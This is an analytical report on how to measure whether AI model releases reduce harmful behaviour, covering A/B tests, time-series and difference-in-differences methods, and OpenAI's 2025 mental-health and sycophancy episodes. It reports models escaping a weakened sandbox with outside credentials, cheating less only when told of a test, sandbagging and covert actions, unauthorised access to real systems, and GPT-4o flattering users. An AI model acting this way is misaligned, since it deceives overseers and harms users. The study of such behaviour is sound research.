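In November 2026 Anthropic reported one of its largest improvements so far. It ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Most tasks could be solved only by going outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1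 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer called cheema objected that Anthropic had offered almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had measured how often it made some difference. In a separate set of automated audits, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether recognition of a test had shaped a choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. This figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, but the scores for other models help to put the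 sandbox result in context:

| | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness shaped a choice in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox more than six times as often. If the audit scores are a fair guide to awareness in the sandbox, something other than awareness must have caused most of that difference, and it may also explain Mythos 5.2's low rate. However, the audits used different scenarios, and the scores may be too low. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepted in its 2026 Risk Report that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

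A small outside experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
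| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The line telling the models that they were in a test hardly affected the old model but cut the new one's cheating by four fifths. The new release's apparent gain was therefore more than twice as large with the line as without it. This pattern makes a reported gain misleading, although a real improvement of 40% remained without the line.

The result comes from one task, which peralice chose because a similar change had been the most revealing in earlier work. The research had taken only a couple of days, and peralice described it as very tentative. A model that is told about a test may also behave differently from one that works this out itself. But peralice found a similar contrast elsewhere. Across a benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, while on other work the two seemed about equally prone to overstate their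 results or exploit weak grading.

### Changing the framing for open models

Outsiders can run larger experiments on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 such models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. One framing presented the situation as real, and another warned that a grader would assess the response. They then counted how often the models complied, first with a language model as the grader and then with a simple search for keywords. The averages were:

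| Framing | Compliance, language-model grader | Compliance, keyword grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| "Real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% | 17.4% |

Testing 35 models with four added framings gave 140 comparisons with the original requests. The difference was statistically significant in 21 of them with the language-model grader and in one with the keyword grader. A developer that used only the keyword grader would have concluded that framing made almost no difference.

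Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance by slightly more than mentioning a grader did. This is also surprising, because it should have raised compliance if the models behaved well only when they suspected a test. Perhaps both sentences made the request sound more serious. Calling a situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on some models, raising compliance by 30 percentage points in one, Qwen2-7B.

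Nayan and colleagues examined one model more closely, comparing 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the task was real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing, but clear compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. An increase in ambiguous answers made up most of the difference. A grader that counted anything short of an outright refusal as a failure would therefore report that failures rose from 83.5% to 89.3%, while one that counted only clear compliance as a failure would report almost no change.

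Random variation is unlikely to explain the larger effects. When the researchers gave models identical harmless prompts under different labels, the average difference was only 0.14 points. But the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and sensitivity to a sentence in the prompt may have little to do with recognising a test unaided. Many models that seemed good at spotting tests were relying on the format, as their accuracy dropped sharply when a test could look like casual chat and real use could look like a benchmark.

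### When awareness does not improve behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave badly. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from 2026, describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark. Muse Spark mentioned tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before, but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed.

OpenAI found something similar in o3. As metagaming increased during capability training, the rate of misaligned actions on one test fluctuated but ended close to where it started. On another test, which gives the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between late capability training and release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that thinks about how someone will grade it can also guess wrongly what the grader wants.

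Believing that it is being tested can even make a model less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when their actions seem to have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a serious case in which Claude models mistakenly believed they were in a test and gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Their instructions had said that they were in a simulation.

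If recognising a test makes a model behave worse, test results can understate a safety gain. Suppose both releases in the first example failed 2% of the time in real work and 20% when they recognised a test. The old release, which recognises 10% of the prompts, would fail 3.8% of the test, and the new one, which recognises 60%, would fail 12.8%. The developer might cancel the new release even though it was just as safe as the old one.

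Nayan and colleagues altered the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing the model towards the idea of real use made it safer, while pushing it towards the idea of a test made it comply with more harmful requests, with a shift of about 7.5 points. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The direction of the effect is the reverse of what Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5.

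The strength of the intervention also mattered. When Nayan and colleagues altered one layer in each of three other models, the models' ability to tell tests from real use hardly changed, whereas altering three layers of Llama at once had clear effects on several tasks. A suppression experiment that finds no change, like Anthropic's on financial crimes, could mean either that awareness of being tested made no difference or that the researchers did not suppress it enough.

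## Isolating the effect of a release in live use

A developer can avoid the problem of models recognizing tests by counting failures in real conversations. But that failure rate also changes for reasons other than the release. To isolate the release's effect, the developer has to estimate how often the old model would have failed with the same users over the same days.

### What random assignment guarantees

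The most reliable method is to keep some randomly chosen users on the old model. Technology companies call this an A/B test. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running over 20,000 A/B tests a year by 2020 (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, 2020).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes how the social media platform RedNote assigned users to groups when it tested a new model for its AI search. A fixed function turned each user's ID into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number determined the user's group. Each group received 10% of live traffic. This method keeps each user in the same group on every visit and makes the assignment unrelated to the user's characteristics.

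Because users are assigned to the groups at random, the groups are alike on average in everything that came before the test, including things nobody recorded, such as how lonely the users are. Both groups also use the product at the same time, so a news story or a school holiday affects them equally. If the test ran properly and one group's failure rate is lower by more than chance would explain, the release caused the difference.

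Companies can check whether a test ran properly. Kohavi and colleagues give an example with 821,588 users in one group and 815,482 in the other. The difference is small, but fair assignment would produce a split this uneven only about twice in a million tries, so they would throw the result out. A company can also run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of measures should then show a "significant" difference by chance, and a higher share points to a bias. This test can reveal leftover effects from an earlier experiment on the same users, which could be a particular problem for a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

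Random assignment makes the users comparable, but their conversations may diverge once the test begins. In the earlier worked example, the new release failed in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of those involving distress, which made up 1% of the total, so its overall failure rate was 0.149%. Suppose a warmer release fails at the same rate in each kind of conversation, but people in distress have twice as many conversations with it. Its overall failure rate is then 0.197%, about a third higher. This increase is an effect of the release, and the A/B test measures it, whereas an offline test that gave both releases the same prompts would show no change.

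### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test can only detect changes in the outcomes that the company measures, and for a consumer product these are often how much people use it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers run an A/B test of every model update to see whether it increases engagement, measured over one week. In April 2025 OpenAI relied on similar measures when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

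The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are angry, mistaken or about to do something rash.

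OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. The company then A/B tested it with a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses, and how they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the update. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that four employees said users preferred responses from the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

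Neither kind of test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process did not include one.

OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that some were concerned about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which suggests a clearer warning. By both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the figures from users were good.

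The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system message that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

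Nothing suggests that the random assignment went wrong. The users in the test probably did prefer HH, partly because people like being flattered. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad decision. OpenAI needed to have a grader label a sample of responses from each group for sycophancy, and to treat a rise as a reason not to launch.

A longer test might also have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Kohavi and colleagues report that A/B tests usually last a week or two, and that companies keep some users on the old version for longer to see whether the early results hold. A harm such as emotional dependence on a chatbot could take more than two weeks to appear.

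The result of an A/B test also depends on which version is used for comparison. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had made the model too sycophantic. An A/B test that counted sycophancy would have shown how much worse HH was than GG, but not whether GG was acceptable. To judge that, a developer has to look at the failure rate in each group as well as the difference between them.

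By August OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly in live tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's main non-reasoning model than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. OpenAI based these figures on a random sample of responses, called them preliminary, and did not give the underlying rates.

### How many conversations a live test needs

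For sycophancy, even a small A/B test would have been large enough. Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a release has cut some failure from 10 cases per 100,000 conversations to 5. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ again as the old and new failure rates, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

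The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, so the test will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With *p*₀ = 0.0001 and *p*₁ = 0.00005, the formula gives about 470,000 conversations per group. The developer would expect about 47 failures in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

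The same formula gives very different answers for other changes:

| Change to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Invented case: sycophancy rises from 5% to 10% of responses | about 430 |
| Harassment on OpenAI's hard prompts, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (29.4% to 19.0%) | about 260 |
| Harassment in live ChatGPT use, same releases (70.4 to 56.0 per 100,000) | about 480,000 |
| 10 to 7.5 per 100,000 | about 2.2 million |
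| 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 | about 4.7 million |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it, as Kohavi and colleagues point out. Detecting the same percentage reduction in a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations.

Williams and colleagues based OpenAI's published live rates on about 200,000 conversations for each of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Samples of that size would reveal a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000 less than half the time. For harassment, the rates imply about 141 cases with GPT-5.1 and 112 with GPT-5.2. If the true harassment rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. So the 20% fall in live harassment may be due to chance, and even if it is real, the release may not have caused it.

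The formula assumes that conversations are independent. In an A/B test, however, the developer assigns users to each version, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If every user has *m* conversations and the correlation between them is ρ, the developer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many conversations. With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the 470,000 becomes about 680,000.

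Grader errors further increase the number of conversations needed. If the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations in every 100,000, the measured rates become 20 and 15 per 100,000. A real reduction of 50% then looks like 25%, and the developer needs 1.1 million conversations per group to detect it. Random assignment cannot correct this error because it affects both groups.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could easily find enough conversations for a test. Grading them is harder, and so is deciding how many people should use a release that might be worse. Companies usually start with a small share of users and increase it if nothing goes wrong, sometimes using software that stops the test automatically. Kohavi and colleagues note that companies can detect only egregious problems from the earliest results. If a failure that affects 1 conversation in 10,000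 became twice as common, the increase would easily be missed at that stage.

### Comparing the rates before and after a release

Without a control group, a developer can compare failure rates before and after a release. An outsider with access to ChatGPT's traffic might do this to check OpenAI's claim that the October 2025 update reduced undesired responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The comparison assumes that the failure rate would have stayed the same without the update.

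A release can easily break this assumption, even if the model itself is no safer. The release may include new features that attract different requests. People may spend the first few days trying to provoke the new model. The company may change the system message at the same time, or start using a stricter grader. A news event in the same week can change what people ask about.

In the GPT-4o rollback, for example, OpenAI changed the system message late on Sunday and began replacing the model the next day. Comparing sycophancy on Saturday with sycophancy the following Wednesday would mix the effect of restoring the old model with that of any new instructions that remained in place. Even a comparison of Sunday with Monday would be unclear, because both changes began within those two days.

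A developer can remove the effect of a new grader by rescoring the old responses with it. OpenAI did this for its hard prompts, recalculating GPT-5's failure rates after its graders changed. The effects of a new feature or a news event are much harder to remove.

Failure rates can also change a great deal while the release stays the same. Williams and colleagues followed OpenAI's tracked behaviours week by week and compared the variation within a release with the change from one release to the next. At the median, the variation within a release was larger. For a typical behaviour, a developer who compared one week before a release with one week after could therefore mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger.

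OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each release was in use, so some of the variation within a release came from changes to the product. Chance must also have played a part. If the 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations were spread evenly over four weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week. Counts of three one week and seven the next would be unremarkable, although the second is more than double the first. The variation within releases therefore does not mean that releases matter less than changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because the data covered too little of its time in use.

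To check whether the failure rate changed by more than its usual variation after a release, a developer can pick several dates on which nothing was released, calculate the change in failure rate around each one, and compare these with the change around the real release. If failures fell by 20% after the release but often rise or fall by that much without one, the fall is weak evidence that the update worked.

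### An early dispute over changes in ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, outside researchers Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model kept the same product name across versions. Because the questions were fixed, changes in what users asked could not affect the results.

The most striking result came from asking GPT-4 whether a number was prime. The first version of the paper tested 500 numbers, all of them prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

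*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper, repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Neither was working out the answer, so testing only primes had made a change in guessing habits look like a collapse in ability. The critique also objected that the coding test checked whether the model's entire output would run, but not whether the code was correct. The June version often failed because it added text around its code.

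In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 non-primes. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 did better than the critique suggested it would, probably because of the choice of numbers. The critique had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The revised paper drew its non-primes at random, so many were easy to recognise as even or as multiples of 5. The same two versions of GPT-4 therefore showed an enormous decline, a moderate one or mainly a change in how the model tended to answer, depending on the numbers tested.

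The critique accepted that the model's behaviour had changed, which can be just as disruptive for someone whose software depends on it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June. But all these tests were offline, so they could not measure how often ChatGPT's users encountered the changes.

### Extending the earlier trend

If failures were already becoming less common before a release, a before-and-after comparison will overstate the release's effect because it includes the decline that would have happened anyway. Suppose the failure rate starts at 60 per 100,000 and drops by 1 each week for 20 weeks, and a release halfway through has no effect. The rate averages 55.5 in the first ten weeks and 45.5 in the next ten, so the release appears to have cut failures by 18%.

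An interrupted time series avoids this error by extending the earlier trend past the release and comparing it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*. Their formula, as corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2020), is

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X*ₜ + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*ₜ

*Y*ₜ is the outcome at time *T*, *T*₀ is the date of the change, and *X*ₜ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is any difference between the new trend and the old one. The original formula had *T* instead of *T* − *T*₀ in the last term. β₂ would then describe a jump at the start of the records, perhaps years before the change, and a reader could badly misjudge the immediate effect.

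Lopez Bernal and colleagues apply the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. Admissions fell by about 11% relative to the earlier trend, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed this estimate.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the outcome at the same time. In Italy, hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many cases doctors diagnosed. A revised grader can create the same problem for an AI developer, and a sudden change caused by a new feature or system message launched with the model would also look like an effect of the release.

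AI releases also follow one another so quickly that there may be little earlier data from which to project a trend. The GPT-5.1 conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues span only four weeks, and those for GPT-5.2 include the Christmas holidays. Adjusting for the season would take at least a year of data. A developer can use a series that long, but it would span several releases, and the developer would have to account for the effect of each one.

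Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest several ways to strengthen the design. One is to follow a second outcome that the change should not affect. If an update targets harassment but factual errors also fall by a fifth that week, something else has probably changed. Another is to withdraw the change and see whether the effect goes away, which a developer can do with a rollback that changes nothing else. They also advise deciding in advance whether to look for a jump, a new trend or both, because choosing after seeing the data makes it more likely that chance will be mistaken for an effect.

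### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

When some users get a release before others, those still waiting can serve as the comparison. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in their failure rate from the change among the users who have switched. Suppose paying subscribers get the new release first:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, who switch | 40 per 100,000 | 25 per 100,000 | −15 |
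| Free users, who wait | 30 per 100,000 | 24 per 100,000 | −6 |

The estimated effect is a fall of 9 per 100,000. The groups can start with different failure rates because the calculation uses only the changes. A news event that raises both rates by the same amount doesn't change the estimate.

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release, the rate among subscribers would have changed by the same amount as the rate among free users. The subscribers' rate would then have reached 34 per 100,000, so the release cut failures by 26%. If we assume instead that the subscribers' rate would have fallen by the same proportion as the free users' rate, which fell by a fifth, it would have reached 32, and the release cut failures by 22%. When the groups start at different levels and their rates are changing, the two assumptions cannot both be true, so the developer has to decide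 which is more plausible.

The assumption fails if anything besides the release affects the groups differently. The company may give subscribers a new tool at the same time, or tighten its filters only for free users. The problem is worse when users choose the new model themselves. Someone might switch because they are about to start a difficult coding project, and their conversations would have changed even if they had kept the old model.

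Researchers often check whether the groups followed similar trends before the change. This helps, but the parallel trends assumption is about what would have happened afterwards without the change, which nobody can observe. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that the assumption cannot be tested when everyone who switches does so at once. If groups switch at different times, some versions of it can be partly tested.

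The usual check, which compares trends before a change, can fail to rule out a difference large enough to overturn the result. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined how the gradual adoption of a system for consulting doctors online affected antibiotic prescribing. In the year before late adopters got the system, their prescribing did not depart significantly from the comparison group's. The estimated gap was 0.4 items per 1,000 patients a month, with a margin of error from −0.3 to 1.1. But when the researchers allowed for the possibility that the small earlier difference in trends was real and would have continued, the system's estimated effect was no longer significant in any period.

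Egami and Yamauchi (2021), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, show how researchers can use data from several earlier periods to test the assumption, make the estimate more precise, and relax the assumption. If the gap between subscribers and free users had been shrinking by 2 per 100,000 every week, for instance, a developer could assume that it would have kept shrinking at that pace.

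Gradual rollouts create a further difficulty once some of the comparison users have switched. Suppose two groups both start with 30 failures per 100,000. The release cuts the rate by 5 in a group's first week with it and by another 5 in the second:

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches in week 1 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Switches in week 2 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Between weeks 1 and 2, both groups improve by 5, so the release appears to have no effect if the analysis uses the early group as the comparison for the late one. Standard difference-in-differences can include such comparisons, and statisticians have developed alternatives that avoid the problem. The simplest precaution is to compare new switchers only with people still waiting for the release.

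A developer can solve much of the problem by choosing at random who switches first. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that the standard estimate is then an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the release's effects, though the weights may not be the ones the developer would have picked. The developer no longer has to assume parallel trends. This method suits a company that wants everyone to have the new model eventually, but the company needs to leave enough time between the first users and the last for effects to appear. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, which was too soon to observe any effect that takes a week to develop.

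### Correcting a forecast for replay bias

Before a release, the new model has no live traffic to compare with the old model's. A developer can instead replay past conversations with both models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and compare the results, which cancels bias that the replay adds to both. The correction below uses the old model's real failure rate to turn that comparison into a forecast of the new model's failure rate. The correction is original to this report, and Williams and colleagues do not use it.

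As before, Y is the old model and X the new one, and an arrow marks a rate from replay. Suppose replay reproduces a fraction *b* of the old model's real failure rate:

*r*(Y→Y) = *b* × *r*(Y)

If the same fraction applies to the new model, and users go on asking for the same things, then

*r*(X→Y) = *b* × *r*(X)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *b*, and rearranging gives the forecast:

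*r*(X) = *r*(Y) × *r*(X→Y) / *r*(Y→Y)

Suppose the old model fails 30 times per 100,000 in real use and 20 times per 100,000 in replay, and the new model fails 10 times per 100,000 in replay. The forecast for the new model in real use is 30 × (10 ÷ 20) = 15 per 100,000. The uncorrected forecast would be 10, which overstates the improvement because part of the drop from 30 comes from the replay.

This assumes that the replay misses the same fraction of each model's failures. If it instead misses 10 failures per 100,000 for either model, the right forecast is 20. If it misses a third of the old model's failures and none of the new model's, the right forecast is 10.

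Williams and colleagues published what appear to be the rates needed to try the correction on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of release. For harassment it helps every time:

| | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast | Real rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |

The corrected forecast is closer to the real rate in 13 of the 27 cases, further away in 13, and equally close in one. The correction reduces the median error from a factor of about 1.55 to 1.42, but it makes some of the largest errors worse. For self-harm with GPT-5.2, for example, the real rate was 5.0 per 100,000, and the correction lowers the forecast from 1.3 to 1.0.

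One reason is that the correction combines three uncertain rates. In the example with rates of 30, 10 and 20, samples of 200,000 conversations would contain about 60, 20 and 40 failures. If the three counts are independent, the forecast of 15 has a margin of error from about 8 to 27. For behaviours with only a few cases, the noise the correction adds can easily outweigh the bias it removes.

The bias also varies between models. For harassment, replay reproduced 86% of GPT-5's real rate, 49% of GPT-5.1's and 67% of GPT-5.2's. The correction still helped because replay produced too few cases for every model, so adjusting upwards moved the estimate in the right direction even when the size of the adjustment was wrong.

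## Updates measured both on tests and in live use

Developers have occasionally published both test results and live measurements for the same update. The most detailed example is an update OpenAI made on October 3, 2025 to improve how GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, responded to people in distress. OpenAI estimated the improvement using three methods, each of which gave a different result.

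### OpenAI's October 2025 mental-health update

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. For each area OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses, which it calls a taxonomy. It then measured how often responses fell short:

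- An automated grader scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.
- OpenAI estimated the change in production traffic.
- Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o.

| | Compliance on the test | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in live traffic | Fall according to clinicians |
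|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI announced a reduction of 65% to 80%, the range of its live estimates. This was a fairly restrained choice, since the company could have advertised the 94% from its test. The test showed a larger gain than live use did for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance, but not for self-harm. In every area, the clinicians found a smaller gain than either the test or the live estimates showed.

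The columns differ in baseline as well as setting. The test and live figures compare the October model with the August 15 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4o gave undesired responses to 40% of the clinicians' prompts on psychosis and mania. A 39% cut would bring the October model's rate down to 24.4%. That would be a 59% cut from the August version if its rate on the same prompts had been 60%, but only a 19% cut if its rate had been 30%. OpenAI did not publish clinicians' ratings of the August version. In its original system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the main non-reasoning model did worse than GPT-4o on some categories of hard prompts and better on others, so it isn't obvious which was easier to improve on.

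The live figure for self-harm also reflects changes other than the new model. OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to the model together with "additional safeguards", and around the same time it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If the new model alone cut failures by 61%, as it did on the test, the safeguards would have needed to prevent only a tenth of the remaining failures to reach 65%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two other self-harm tests, on which failures fell by 47% and 44%. If those tests better reflect the model's own effect, the safeguards would have had to prevent about a third of the remaining failures.

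OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them on the August version only afterwards. A new model tends to look good on prompts chosen because its predecessor failed them, which may partly explain why failures on these two tests fell by 90% or more. But the update also targeted these areas, so a large real improvement would not be surprising.

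Finally, the clinicians often disagreed about whether a response was acceptable, with agreement rates ranging from 71% to 77%. Random grading errors make a percentage reduction look smaller. If each response really is either acceptable or not, and each clinician independently gets it wrong 15% of the time, two clinicians would agree on 74.5% of responses. If the true failure rate then fell from 40% to 14%, a reduction of 65%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 24.8%, a reduction of 42%. Grading errors on this scale could therefore explain most of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the live ones, even if the live ones are correct.

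The clinicians may also have noticed problems that the other measurements missed. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a response could follow them and still seem unhelpful to a psychiatrist. But the clinicians were not fully independent, because some of those who advised OpenAI had written ideal responses for it.

### What the live percentages leave out

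OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind its live percentages, but it did estimate how common the conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, as Platformer pointed out.

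About 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Readers can't tell how many of the August model's responses to those 100 messages fell short. If 10 did, a 65% reduction would leave three or four, and if 50 did, it would leave 17 or 18.

Such rare messages are also hard to find. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20,000 would produce 50 false alarms per million, half of the estimated total. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. These false alarms need not distort the percentage reduction much, since a model has little opportunity to mishandle a crisis when there isn't one. Missed cases are a bigger concern because people who express distress indirectly may never be counted, and the update may have helped them less.

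OpenAI does not describe a control group for these estimates, so a change in what users were asking about could have affected them too.

### The same models, scored again

OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these. In November 2025, sixteen days after the announcement, it published new scores for the August and October versions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The failure rates on the tests were:

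| | October card | Reduction | November card | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% | 74.9% → 5.6% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% | 31.2% → 1.4% | 96% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% → 6.7% | 47% | 10.7% → 10.7% | 0% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% → 11.0% | 44% | 14.2% → 5.7% | 60% |

The August version's failure rate for emotional reliance dropped by more than a third between the two cards, although the model was the same. The percentage reduction from the August version to the October version hardly changed, because the October version's rate dropped by a similar proportion. For self-harm intent, the October figures showed a 47% reduction, but the November figures showed no improvement. OpenAI does not explain the differences. The graders or prompts may have changed, and chance may have contributed if the test sets were small.

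### Later releases

GPT-5.1 gave OpenAI another chance to compare the two kinds of evidence. Before the launch it ran A/B tests and measured undesired responses in the same three areas. It reported only the direction of each change and how confident it was. The comparisons are with the previous GPT-5 models:

| | Failures on the hard test | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 5.6% → 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
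| Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% → 5.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| Instant, self-harm | Intent 10.7% → 9.1%; instructions 5.7% → 5.0% | No change, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 53.4% → 31.6% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% → 21.5% | Better, high confidence |
| Thinking, self-harm | Intent 4.1% → 4.2%; instructions 2.1% → 5.0% | Better, low confidence |

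In three of the six comparisons, the test and the live measurement point in opposite directions. Most of these live results could easily be noise, since the A/B tests were small and the failures extremely rare. But one of the three includes the only live result in which OpenAI had high confidence, the improvement in emotional reliance with GPT-5.1 Thinking.

OpenAI's description of the tests suggests an explanation. In a typical test, the new model writes the next response in a very long conversation where an earlier model has already behaved badly. A model could respond worse at that point and still be less likely to let a conversation reach it.

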